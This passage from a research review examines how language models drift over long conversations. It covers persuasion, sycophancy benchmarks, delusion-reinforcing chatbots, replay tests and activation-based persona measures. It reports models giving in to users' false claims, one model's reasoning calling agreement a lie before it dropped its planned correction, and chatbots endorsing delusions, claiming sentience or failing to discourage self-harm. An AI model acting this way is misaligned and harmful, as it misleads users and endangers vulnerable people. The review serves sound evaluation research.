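The researchers also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated beliefs changed mostly within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Geng and colleagues suggest that longer conversations give models more opportunities to adapt their actions, but this mostly restates the result.

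Differences between the two tests may be part of the explanation. The stated-belief question is a forced choice on the proposition the models have been debating, so a model that concedes in round two has nothing left to change. The behaviour question gives the model a new role and lets it write a plan. In the street-artist example, the plan allowed the performance but added a decibel cap, a curfew, volunteer marshals and a report within ten days, and the judge recorded this plan as support for the artists. A model whose view had moved halfway could add or drop many such conditions before the judge's verdict changed. A similar pattern would follow from the evidence account of drift, since two responses with different starting odds will switch at different points as the same evidence accumulates.

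The judge's verdicts are also a rough guide to a model's politics. In the border example, the model denied entry to a business traveller who didn't have their documents. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, though a border officer who favoured open immigration might well have done the same.

### How much of the change is chance

Because replies are partly random, a model can give a different answer the second time even if nothing has happened in between. The obvious control is to ask twice with no exposure. Geng and colleagues report no such repeat, and their significance tests compare the shift rates with zero, the rate for a model that never changes an answer. To see why this matters, suppose that a model picks one side of a question with probability $q$ each time it answers. Two independent answers then differ with probability

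$$2q(1-q)$$

This is 18% at $q = 0.9$ and reaches its maximum, 50%, when the model has no preference. Claude Sonnet 4's 24.9% in debate is what a model would produce by chance if it favoured one side of every question about 85% of the time. That is plausible for these questions, because the researchers chose requests on which models disagreed and had the dilemmas written to have no obviously correct answer.

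The published figures allow some rough checks. GPT-5's 54.7% and 72.7% are above the maximum that chance can produce on average, so the arguments clearly had some effect on it. GPT-5 also changed only 1.7% of its stated political views after research, so its answers to those questions were very stable, and the 13.5% after reading must be mostly real. The behaviour figures look less reliable. For every model, the rate after reading is within five percentage points of the rate after research, even though the two activities affected stated views quite differently. A test with a fixed amount of noise would produce this pattern. But noise can't easily explain why behaviour changed more with each round of persuasion, since random answers should differ as often after two rounds as after ten.

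The direction of the changes is better evidence than how many there were. On the 0–100 scale, the seven conservative works moved Grok 4 away from its starting positions by 10 to 56 points, while none of the progressive works moved it by much more than one point. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' progressive-leaning starting positions, which left more room to move in a conservative direction. Both kinds of work put a long text in the context, so length alone can't explain the difference.

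It is harder to tell which content caused the shift. The researchers took a selection of the works and ten political topics, and blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each topic. With the conservative works, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text and 83–90% with up to 200 sentences missing. It seems to have responded to a book's general outlook at least as much as to its arguments on the topic, although a book with 200 sentences removed still contains plenty of argument. This fits the idea that a model treats its context as evidence about what kind of speaker should come next.

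### Yielding and being persuaded

Even a real change of view can be the right response. A model that never changed its mind about a moral dilemma would be a poor adviser, and AIhub leaves open which beliefs should stay fixed. Tests of sycophancy over several turns therefore need to separate justified changes of view from sycophantic ones, which most older tests didn't do.

The *FIGS* benchmark (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) distinguishes giving in to pressure from responding to new evidence. In one example, a team lead is convinced that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the team lead only insists that the chatbot take their side, it should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. If they produce a verified message in which the colleague admits to it, the chatbot should change its view. A test that only counts changes of position would treat a change in either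 case as a failure.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers used the method of an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench, to score 55 scenarios in which the user brings good new evidence partway through. That method counted a change of side in 25. Their own judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those 25, and faulted the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the change. They also repeated another earlier test, SycEval, on 400 questions. Grading the same answers with a different model cut the apparent failures from 93 to 40. Of those 40, 9 were justified corrections and 11 were correct replies that the grader had misread.

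In the main test, a simulated user exchanges five messages with the chatbot and adapts to its replies. Across 390 scenarios, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. About a third of the failures were severe. The most common failure was giving in to pressure without new evidence, which occurred in 33% of conversations on average. The judge never faulted a model for refusing to update on good evidence, so almost all the models' mistakes favoured the user's position.

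Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the failures came after the first reply, and conclude that sycophancy builds over turns. But four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would put 80% of failures there, and the scenarios save most of the pressure for later messages. The failure rates are also higher than one would expect in ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one.

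A system prompt telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, the same prompt made models more likely to ignore or dismiss feelings that users had described. Gemini did this in 5.5% of conversations without the prompt and 41.8% with it, an increase that a test of sycophancy alone would not have detected.

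### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested much longer disputes. The simulated user starts from a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and argues for it for up to 25 turns. It must make a new argument each turn and never concede. The conversation ends early if the model states the falsehood as a general truth in its own voice, which the researchers call a collapse. The false assumptions were 100 factual errors and 100 stereotypes about groups of people.

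| Model | Factual errors: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for factual errors include between 2 and 8 items per model that the model didn't answer correctly even in its first reply. Models resisted stereotypes better, probably because safety training penalises endorsing them. Tang and colleagues suggest that no comparable training teaches a model to defend an ordinary fact against someone who keeps disputing it.

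A five-turn test misses many failures, but the rising total of failures doesn't show that models become more likely to collapse as a conversation continues. Each conversation stops at its first collapse, so the total can only rise. A better measure is the share of surviving conversations that collapse in each period. For Claude Sonnet 5 on factual errors, 20 of the 58 conversations that had survived five turns collapsed in the next five, but only four of the 30 that had survived 15 turns collapsed in the last ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro did become more fragile at first, and 42 of its 49 surviving conversations collapsed between turns 6 and 10. Claude's declining rate could mean that the model settled into its position, or just that it had already collapsed on the items where it was most vulnerable.

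Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply, so researchers can read what a model wrote at the moment of collapse. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Across the models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses that the researchers could examine. A model's stated view can therefore change while the information behind its original answer remains available. This is a reason for caution about using the word "belief" in experiments that only look at replies.

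The model's position weakened after 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 21.6% of those in which it simply disagreed. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have appealed to emotion when the model's position was already weakening.

### Getting worse without changing sides

A model's answers can also deteriorate over a conversation when nobody disputes them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split ordinary tasks into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. To check that the rewording hadn't made the tasks harder, they also gave models all the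 fragments at once as a list.

Across six kinds of task and 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived gradually rather than all at once, and it dropped even in conversations of two turns. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. Models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it even after the user had supplied the real details. Small differences early in a conversation can therefore lead to very different results.

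Huang and colleagues tested this explanation on the maths problems by removing the model's earlier replies from the context, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, rather than to a lack of ability. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that mistakes an incomplete request for a complete one will write a premature answer that misleads it later.

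The more recent *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) still found the loss in questions that require combining several facts, both when models answered from memory and when they could search for documents. The models that scored highest on complete questions weren't always the ones whose scores fell least.

A different answer at turn 20 may therefore have nothing to do with persuasion. The kind of mistakes a model makes helps to show why its answer changed. A model that is yielding to a user should make mistakes that favour the user's view, whereas one that has lost track of the task should make mistakes of all kinds.

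In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models clinical questions with the possible answers spread over several turns. Models became worse at sticking to a correct answer and at rejecting wrong suggestions, by up to 30% on average. Models that had at first declined to choose accepted later suggestions at nearly the same rate whether they were correct or incorrect, and this rate reached 50% in some cases. A model that judged suggestions on their merits would have accepted more of the correct ones.

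### Distress with and without delusion

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, June 2026) simulated conversations with people in growing distress, which are closer to the ones that worry clinicians than arguments about traffic lights are. The researchers based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Each user talked to a chatbot for 16 turns, moving from casual conversation through mild and moderate distress to four final turns that included thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others.

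Every user appeared in two versions with the same opening turns and the same rise in distress. In one version, the user also held a delusional belief: that the chatbot was sentient, that they had a special emotional bond with it, or that they had received a spiritual revelation. Comparing the versions separates the delusion's effect on the chatbot's replies from the effect of distress alone. An LLM judge scored each reply for whether it confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or directed the user to professional or personal support.

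Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusional content in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for three smaller open-weight models. Without the delusion, all six models were below 6%. The smaller models also offered less help to delusional users, who needed it most. In the final four turns, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to support at least once in 66% of conversations without the delusion and 22% with it. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B directed delusional users to support more often than the three smaller models did.

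The weaker models could recognise the distress behind the strange beliefs when asked to assess it. When the researchers had models rate the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in 94–100% of the final turns without a delusion and 88–99% of those with one. Because the prompt asked for these ratings, they don't show whether the models recognised distress unprompted. The models were no less likely to enable harm to delusional users when their own assessment was in the context. Aquilina and colleagues call this a gap between recognition and intervention.

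The researchers suspect that the failure builds up as a model accepts one delusional premise after another. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises correlated with fewer interventions (−0.44), while in the other conversations the correlation was weakly positive. Accumulation could explain this, but a model that handles delusions badly would show both long runs and few interventions even if neither caused the other. The researchers also varied how quickly distress rose and found almost no effect, but this was a weak test of accumulation because every schedule put either eight or ten delusional turns before the final four.

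The split between models can't be attributed to one cause either. The two models that did well are commercial, and the other four are open-weight models that may differ from them in both size and training. Llama-3.3-70B is far larger than OLMo-3-7B but still did much worse than the two commercial models, which suggests that size alone isn't enough.

### What simulated users get wrong

All of these results depend on simulated users, which researchers have recently begun to compare with real ones. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Giving it examples of real messages or telling it to be terse changed its style, but it was still easy to tell apart from a person. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users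 with real people on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap. The simulated users lacked some common human behaviours and did things that people didn't.

These differences can change the result of a test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that in customer-service tasks, GPT-4o playing a customer was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for real people. The simulated customers also volunteered everything the agent needed and never became really annoyed. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones. Laban and colleagues think their own cooperative simulated users also make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is with real users.

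Tests of sycophancy are more likely to overstate than understate how often models collapse, because their users are unusually stubborn and articulate. In SPINE, the user was Claude Sonnet 5, which was given a list of 24 rhetorical tactics and told never to give up. On factual errors, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 50% of conversations with this user, but in only 20% when the user followed a fixed script from SYCON Bench. The rate at 25 turns was 92% with Sonnet 5 as the user and 75% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Few people would argue a point for 25 turns, and those who did would probably repeat themselves. The collapse rates therefore show how models behave under sustained, skilled pressure, and comparisons between models are safer than the absolute numbers. Even the comparisons need some care, because Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge and one of the models tested.

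Delusional users are even harder to imitate. Aquilina and colleagues had clinically trained raters check the simulated messages. Their ratings agreed well with the intended level of distress but only moderately on whether a message was delusional. Real conversations of this kind may also last for weeks, with breaks to sleep and talk to other people, whereas the simulated ones ended after 16 turns.

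Simulated conversations can each look plausible while the whole set lacks the variety of real users, so *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares them as a group with 1,000 real conversations. Rare users may matter most for drift, and simulated users that behave like an average person will not represent them.

These experiments can also detect only some kinds of change. SPINE's user can't be convinced, and the distress in *Lost in Delusion* rises on schedule whatever the chatbot writes. Both designs make the shifts user-directed. To detect a feedback loop, an experiment needs a user whose beliefs respond to the chatbot's replies. To detect a model-originated shift, it needs a user who isn't pushing towards the outcome the researchers are looking for.

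## Replaying real people's conversations

A replay test uses messages that real people wrote. This avoids relying on simulated users, who are often too stubborn, polite or talkative to stand in for real ones. Researchers can also change how much of the earlier conversation the model is given while keeping the user's latest message the same, which they can't do by only reading transcripts.

### How a replay test works

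Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Take a recorded conversation between a person and a chatbot.
2. Cut it off right after one of the person's messages.
3. Give the text up to the cut to the model being tested, and let it write the next reply.
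4. Have an LLM judge score that reply.
5. Discard the new reply, restore the one that the original chatbot wrote, and move the cut to the person's next message.
6. To measure the effect of context, go back to the same cuts and include more of the conversation that came before.

The tested model receives the recorded replies in the same format as its own, a technique called *prefilling*. Because step 5 discards each new reply, a mistake at one cut can't affect the next, and every model answers the same messages.

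Suppose a chatbot endorses delusions more often at turn 200 than at turn 10 in a set of chat logs. The accumulated context may have changed its behaviour. But the user may also have become more convinced and started to ask more leading questions, and people who keep talking for 200 turns may differ from those who stop after 10. A replay gives the model the same user message $x$ after a short context and after a long one, then compares the probability of a reply $y$ in each case, $p(y \mid x, c_{\text{short}})$ and $p(y \mid x, c_{\text{long}})$. Any difference beyond chance must therefore come from the added text.

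Two further controls help to narrow down the cause. The first replays the conversation unchanged to measure chance variation. Li and colleagues, who replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", ran this control for one of their models and found that the replacements improved results more than rerunning alone did. The second control tests whether the length of the replies matters. In 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the reply it replaced. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared once. In those tasks, the earlier replies lowered scores because of their content, not their length.

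### What DelusionEval measured

Moore and colleagues divided the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages. They used software and then manual review to select stretches that made sense without the earlier conversation and clearly showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours. This produced 589 different histories, some used for more than one behaviour, for a total of 677. The paper's summary describes 12,591 messages from users, but that count seems to include the chatbots' messages and the repeated histories, because 677 histories averaging 18.6 messages come to almost exactly that number.

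The behaviours fall into five groups:

- sycophancy, such as telling users that their ideas have grand significance
- delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient
- relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest
- facilitating self-harm or violence
- discouraging self-harm or violence.

GPT-5.1 scored each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and a cutoff converted the score to a yes or no. On messages that people had also labelled, the result matched the human majority 79.8% of the time. That is good enough to compare large groups of replies, but not to trust small differences.

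The table gives results for the 16 models on four of the behaviours, as a percentage of replies. Higher is better only in the last column.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents its sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 9.7 | 14.3 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4.0 | 13.9 | 26.0 | 63.4 |
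| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 40.8 | 47.7 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 32.6 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
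| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7 | 48.9 | 53.7 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 endorsed delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, although GPT-5.4 almost never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the newer Flash-Lite model did worse than its predecessor. Larger models weren't always better either. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, expressed romantic interest about a third as often as Opus 4.7, the largest.

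Qwen3.5-9B also had lower rates than the much larger Qwen model, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies. Its low rates elsewhere are therefore poor evidence of good judgement, and a model that barely engaged with what users wrote could get similar scores.

Giving GPT-5.4 or the larger Qwen model more time to reason before replying changed little. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model often justified a reply by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay, which may explain why. In one case, a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the model's "inception". The model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love made it "alive", and it replied in character.

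It is misleading to compare the tested models with the original chatbots, which endorsed delusions much more often than any of them. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when Moore and colleagues ran it again on the same histories, it endorsed delusions in 36.7% of replies, compared with 85.4% originally. Some of the drop arises because they chose conversations in which the original replies showed the behaviour. Replies are partly random, so a new set from an identical model would usually show it less. The original chatbots may also have had other instructions, memories of earlier chats or a different version of the model. Comparisons between the tested models are more reliable, because all their replies were generated after the histories were chosen.

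### Adding 350 earlier messages

For GPT-5.4, Moore and colleagues also restored up to 400 of the messages that came before each history. In conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with no added messages and in 41.1% with 350 added messages. Delusional content also became more common, and the model discouraged violence less often.

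A failure here means only that the reply didn't discourage self-harm. None of GPT-5.4's replies in the main test facilitated it. The judge also scored every reply in a history, so a normal answer to an unrelated message could count as a failure. The 40 histories behind the figure come from six people.

The size of the increase is also uncertain because the researchers tested each depth only on cases with that many earlier messages, but included every case in the baseline. The 41.1% therefore describes conversations that had already lasted at least 350 messages, while the 30.0% also includes shorter ones. If long conversations contain harder cases, the failure rate would rise even if the added messages had no effect. The researchers repeated the analysis using the same histories at every depth for delusional content and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

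They also tested whether the added messages simply gave the model more examples of bad behaviour to continue. To do this, they fitted the equation

$$y = a + b_1\,\frac{N}{100} + b_2\,\frac{r}{0.1} + \text{noise}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, $N$ is the number of added messages, and $r$ is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. With $r$ held constant, every 100 added messages raised relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional content by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm were too small to distinguish from zero.

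Persistence of the same behaviour therefore can't explain the whole effect. But the equation doesn't separate length from content, because all the added messages came from the same troubled conversation. They could have affected the model through the user's growing conviction, or through behaviours other than the one being scored. To find out whether length matters, researchers would need to add the same amount of unrelated text instead.

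### Two weeks of ordinary chat

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) included this control. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for anything they would normally ask one. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in a single conversation. These conversations averaged 90 user messages and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave several models these histories followed by new questions.

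To measure agreement, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a participant's real history, and with a memory profile, which is a model's summary of the participant based on that history. The table shows the percentage of replies that were sycophantic without context, and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

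| Model | No context | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise replies, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile. Testing the profile without the instruction would have shown which was responsible.

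The control used random conversations from a public dataset, joined together until they were as long as the real history. This text contained nothing about the user, but it raised agreement by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. These increases are fairly close to the ones from real history. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, the MIT computer science department's account of the study, Jain suggests that length may sometimes matter more than content.

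The control doesn't quite isolate the effect of length, because the random conversations came from ChatGPT and so contained many examples of an assistant doing what it was asked. If a model takes its context as evidence of how to behave, dozens of obliging replies could make it more obliging even if they contain no information about the user. A long document that isn't a conversation would have been a better test of length alone.

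The figures for individual models also have two limitations. The researchers excluded cases where Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish, which happened with 38% of the real histories and 55% of the random ones. The increases are regression coefficients from an equation with separate terms for gender and political views, so strictly they describe participants who were neither men nor liberals, who made up only eight of the 38. However, the researchers found no significant differences between groups.

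How closely the models mirrored a participant's political views depended on the content of the conversation history. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained government policies with and without a participant's history, and the participant rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. History made no significant difference on average. But the models also guessed each participant's politics, and the explanations matched participants' views more closely when participants rated the guess as more accurate. A very accurate guess was associated with a rise of about a quarter to half a point in the match rating.

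Participants rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs, but the study had no repeat without context to show how much of this was chance.

### The same history can push models in opposite directions

So far, additional history has mostly made models worse or left them unchanged. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that it can also make them safer.

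The transcript came from a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. The researchers then tested five models on new messages from Lee, preceded by no history, the first 50 turns or all 116. In one message, Lee proposed to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and safe behaviour.

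GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The other two models became safer. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 1.96 to 2.79.

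Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as treating earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate". GPT-5.2 took the second approach. When Lee asked for experiments to test the simulation with no earlier conversation, the model treated the request as philosophy and suggested some tests of perception. After 50 turns of increasingly strange claims, it refused and pointed out that Lee's interpretations were becoming fixed. The history gave it a reason for concern that the request alone didn't. This fits the theory that models treat context as evidence, but the theory needs to include evidence about the user's condition as well as about the character the model should play. Models differ in which of these they act on.

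The two tests' different starting points may explain why GPT-5.4 declined in *DelusionEval* despite this result. Nicholls and colleagues began with no history, so the first 50 turns gave the model a lot of new information about Lee. Moore and colleagues began with up to 20 messages that already showed the problem. Adding 350 more would give the model less new information but many more replies to be consistent with. Claude Opus 4.5's results show a hint of the same pattern, with its safety score falling from 2.79 at 50 turns to 2.47 at 116. In a few of the later replies, it steered Lee away from a harmful act but told him that the awakening was real.

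The evidence is thin for such a striking result. It comes from a single conversation, usually with one reply per model and message, and the raters could see how much history each model had received. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) objects that the study covered only five models, used a less controlled, adaptive script and left out delusions about the AI itself. The objection about control is weak, because all five models received the same text. The last objection is only partly right, because Lee's main delusion was about the simulation, but the story also included the chatbot's supposed consciousness.

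### Newer models continuing older models' conversations

Anthropic uses replays to test whether a new Claude model can recover from an older one's mistakes. Users shared the conversations through a feedback button. In December 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of continued conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

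Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved a clear risk. Context alone can't explain the whole gap between that figure and the 36% in the replays, because the two tests used different messages and the replayed conversations had often gone badly. But a developer who tested only single messages would have seen almost no difference between Opus 4.1 and its successors.

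The models ranked differently in a replay test of sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5, the smallest, in 37%. Anthropic attributes this to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, since it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes to a degree users could find excessive. The low figures are also hard to interpret because Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have had little to correct.

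Later tests did select for bad replies. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes having a model continue conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented relationship scenarios, and its rate of sycophancy on relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6. Because other parts of the training also changed, Anthropic doesn't claim that the scenarios caused the improvement.

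In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Both models had the same history, but Opus 4.7 used it to assess the user's situation rather than to infer which answer the user wanted.

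### Inheriting another model's replies

The main weakness of these tests is that the tested model continues a conversation whose earlier replies it didn't write. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of its replies in *DelusionEval*, so if it had written the replies from the start, the 350 earlier messages would probably have been very different. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded replies may put a model in a position it would never reach in a typical conversation.

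Models seem to treat replies that another model wrote as their own. In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 apologised to Lee for getting caught up in the simulation story, which GPT-5 Instant had written. When the researchers revealed the test and asked GPT-4o to assess the conversation, it defended the same replies.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how much inherited replies matter. They tested every combination of nine models, with one model writing all the replies except the last and another writing the last one. If $s_{A\to B}$ is the average score when model $A$ writes the early replies and model $B$ the last, the effect of the switch is

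$$\Delta_{A\to B} = s_{A\to B} - s_{B\to B}$$

The study used 200 conversations from each of two standard tests. One asks ten questions about a passage, and the other adds new formatting and wording requirements over three turns. On each test, 22–25% of the 72 possible switches between models had a statistically significant effect, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The effects were as large as 4 points on the question test and ranged from −8 to +13 points on the requirements test. Some weaker models did better when they continued from a stronger model's replies.

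About 70% of the variation in these effects fits a simple sum:

$$\Delta_{A\to B} \approx \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect of switching, $\alpha_A$ is the influence of the model that wrote the early replies, and $\beta_B$ is how strongly the final model responds to replies that aren't its own. This makes it possible to work out what a replay test gets wrong. When models $B$ and $B'$ continue the same transcript, the difference between their scores is approximately

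$$s_{A\to B} - s_{A\to B'} \approx (s_{B\to B} - s_{B'\to B'}) + (\beta_B - \beta_{B'})$$

Both models inherit the same replies, so the original chatbot's influence cancels out when they are compared. The measured gap between them is the difference they would have shown with their own replies, plus the difference in how they respond to someone else's. On the formatting test, $\beta$ ranged from about −4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +8 for GPT-5-nano, so the second difference could be as large as 12 points.

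An error of that size wouldn't change the main ranking in *DelusionEval*, where Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions 61 points more often than GPT-5.4, but it could easily reverse the 3-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. It is also about as large as GPT-5.4's 11-point increase in failures to discourage self-harm, so some of that increase may come from having so many of another model's replies in the conversation.

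However, these numbers may not apply to delusional conversations. Khraishi and colleagues tested reading and formatting over a few turns, and hundreds of replies from a chatbot that claims to be in love could have a much stronger effect. Researchers also can't measure $\beta$ once for each model and correct for it, because models' values on the two tests were only weakly correlated (about 0.2).

A study's conclusion can depend on whose replies are in the context. When Huang and colleagues replayed real conversations, removing the original chatbots' replies made the answers somewhat worse, but when each model had written its own replies, removing them often made little difference.

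Making a model continue from another model's replies is sometimes realistic, because companies replace models while people are in the middle of long conversations. If someone spent months building a shared fantasy with GPT-4o and was then switched to a newer model, the newer model would be in the situation that *DelusionEval* tests. But a replay that begins deep in the conversation can't show whether the model would have helped to build the fantasy in the first place, which matters more for someone starting a new chat.

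Khraishi and colleagues could let the tested model write all of its own replies because their questions were fixed in advance. The same method can fail with a recorded delusional conversation because the user's messages respond to the original chatbot's replies. If the user thanks the chatbot for confirming that a coincidence was a sign, a tested model that had said it was only a coincidence would be thanked for something it never wrote.

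## Measuring drift inside the model

Replay tests examine a model's replies, so they detect drift only after it has changed them. *The Assistant Axis*, released in January 2026, looks for drift in the model's activations. The researchers defined a measure of how closely a model's internal state resembles its default persona, tracked it through simulated conversations, and tested whether holding it steady made the replies safer.

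### Turning a persona into a number

A language model processes each token in successive stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for that token. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space, and earlier research had found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. The researchers looked for the direction from other characters to the default assistant in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

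They drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. In every role, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 replies per role. An LLM judge picked out the replies in which the model had fully taken on the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in those replies, mostly using a layer in the middle of the model. They also averaged the activations from 1,200 replies that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default average and the mean of the role averages:

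$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}, \qquad v = \frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert}, \qquad p = \langle h, v \rangle$$

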